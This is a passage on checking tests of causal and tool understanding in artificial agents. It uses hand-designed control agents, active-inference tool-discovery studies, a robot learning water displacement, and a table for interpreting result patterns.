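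An experimenter can check the test by giving it to hand-designed agents. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) reports such a check on tests for agents that work with a partner, including some tests meant to require memory. A planning agent with no memory scored 75% on the memory tests, higher than trained agents that had memory, so a high score was poor evidence of memory.

For the raking test, three programs are enough to begin with. The first simulates each object with the true physics before choosing. The second chooses the object most like a tool that worked in training. The third starts with no information about tools and eliminates objects that have failed. With 20 matched pairs, their first choices should be as follows.

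| Program | Correct when the practice-like object works | Correct when another object works |
|---|---|---|
| Simulates each object | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Chooses by likeness | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Learns by elimination | about 6.7 of 20 | about 6.7 of 20 |

If the first program scores badly, doing well on the test takes something besides knowledge of tools. If the second does well in the last column, the conflict problems don't create the intended conflict. If the third does much better than 6.7, it is probably finding out results that the experimenter meant to withhold.

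The agents in Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, show how much such a check can reveal. Active inference is a theory in which an agent acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. In this version, the agent compares all 256 possible plans of four actions and scores each one:

value of a plan = expected reward + expected information.

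The agent moves between two rooms. One contains a tool that reaches vertically, and the other contains a tool that reaches horizontally. If the agent picks up both, it has a compound tool. The reward is either directly beside one of the rooms, where a single tool can reach it, or in a corner that only the compound tool can reach.

An agent with a complete and correct model always got the reward in the fewest possible steps. Two other agents had to learn what their actions did. The Tool State agent had four separate labels for its situation: no tool, vertical, horizontal and both. The Affordance agent used two features, vertical reach and horizontal reach, and could learn about each on its own. Both practised only with rewards that a single tool could reach. When the reward moved to the northeast corner, the Affordance agent immediately built the compound tool in three steps, the minimum,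 although it had never held one. The Tool State agent took about five steps on average because it had to discover what happened when it picked up the second tool.

Easier problems would not have shown this difference, so only the corners work as conflict problems here. During practice, the Tool State agent also solved two new reward locations perfectly at the first attempt, because they needed tools it already knew how to get.

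In the northwest corner task, the number of steps was a misleading measure of what the agent knew. The Affordance agent knew enough to solve the task in four steps, but it first tried the "drop" action, which it had never tried in the left room with empty hands. When Collis and colleagues removed the information term from its score, it took the shortest route. The Tool State agent still didn't, because it didn't know enough. An experimenter who saw only the first result might have concluded that the Affordance agent had to discover the compound tool by trial and error. If a trained agent's exploration can't be switched off, the experimenter could let it explore an empty room before the test. Collis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the two features for the agent, which limits what the study shows about learning but makes the agent more useful for checking a test.

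A robot that learned the water-tube task is an example of an agent that mixes likeness with elimination. Bhat, Mohan and colleagues (2016), in *Humanoid infers Archimedes' principle*, gave the robot a jar of water with a ball floating out of reach. Before dropping in each cylinder, the robot recalled similar objects and averaged their results to predict how much water the new one would displace. When a property had changed, the robot stopped using that property if the prediction was still right and treated it as important if the prediction was wrong.

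| Cylinder | Predicted displacement | Actual displacement | What the robot concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, 420 g, 11.5 cm | none | 365 cm³ | – |
| Blue, otherwise the same | 365 cm³ | 365 cm³ | colour doesn't matter |
| 14 g, same size | 365 cm³ | 24 cm³ | weight matters |
| 125 g, same size | 185 cm³ | 121 cm³ | weight matters |
| 125 g, 6.7 cm | 121 cm³ | 121 cm³ | size doesn't matter |

In *Causal Learning by a Robot with Semantic-Episodic Memory* (Bhat and Mohan, 2020), a robot chose the heavier of two new cylinders and got the ball. The paper reports that the robot's predictions came close to Archimedes' principle for each of the four orders in which it encountered the objects.

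But the robot's conclusion about size holds only for floating objects, which displace their own weight of water. A sunken object displaces its own volume. A 420 g steel cylinder would therefore displace only about 54 cm³, far less than the 365 cm³ the robot would expect from its weight. If offered this cylinder and a floating 300 g wooden one, the robot should choose the steel one and fail. Without such a problem in the water-tube test, researchers would credit the robot with understanding displacement, when it had learned only that heavier objects raise the water more.

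The person who interprets the results should not know which agent is which. In Burden and colleagues' blind analysis, for example, one artificial agent usually failed when a screen was bright green. The analysts had left screen colour out of their analysis and attributed the failures to a slight weakness with lava. A designer who already knew the cause might not have noticed that the test could mislead in this way.

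### Reading the results

With the controls in place, the experimenter can compare the trained agent's pattern of choices with those of the known agents. The table assumes 20 matched pairs and several separately trained networks. In "familiar" problems the practice-like object works, and in "conflict" problems another object does.

| Pattern of results | Explanations left standing |
|---|---|
| High on familiar and conflict problems, in nearly all networks | A causal model; a rival rule that nobody wrote down; a likeness in training that the audit missed |
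| High on familiar problems, with the practice-like object chosen on conflict problems too | The likeness rule; a causal model that a trained habit overrides |
| High on familiar problems, about half right on conflict problems | A mixture of causal knowledge and habit; rejecting the useless object and guessing between the others |
| The same object chosen in both halves of most pairs, and in the preference task | A fixed preference |
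| Near chance on both, with the perception and handling checks passed | No causal model of raking; curiosity; failure to recognise the new room as a raking problem |
| Near chance on both, with a check failed | Almost anything, including a causal model that the agent couldn't use |
| First choices near chance, then rapid improvement once results are visible | Learning within the episode, with or without a general strategy for finding causes |
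| High in some networks and low in others | A training method that produces different rules from different seeds |
| High even with the objects covered | A clue in the room, or memory of earlier results |
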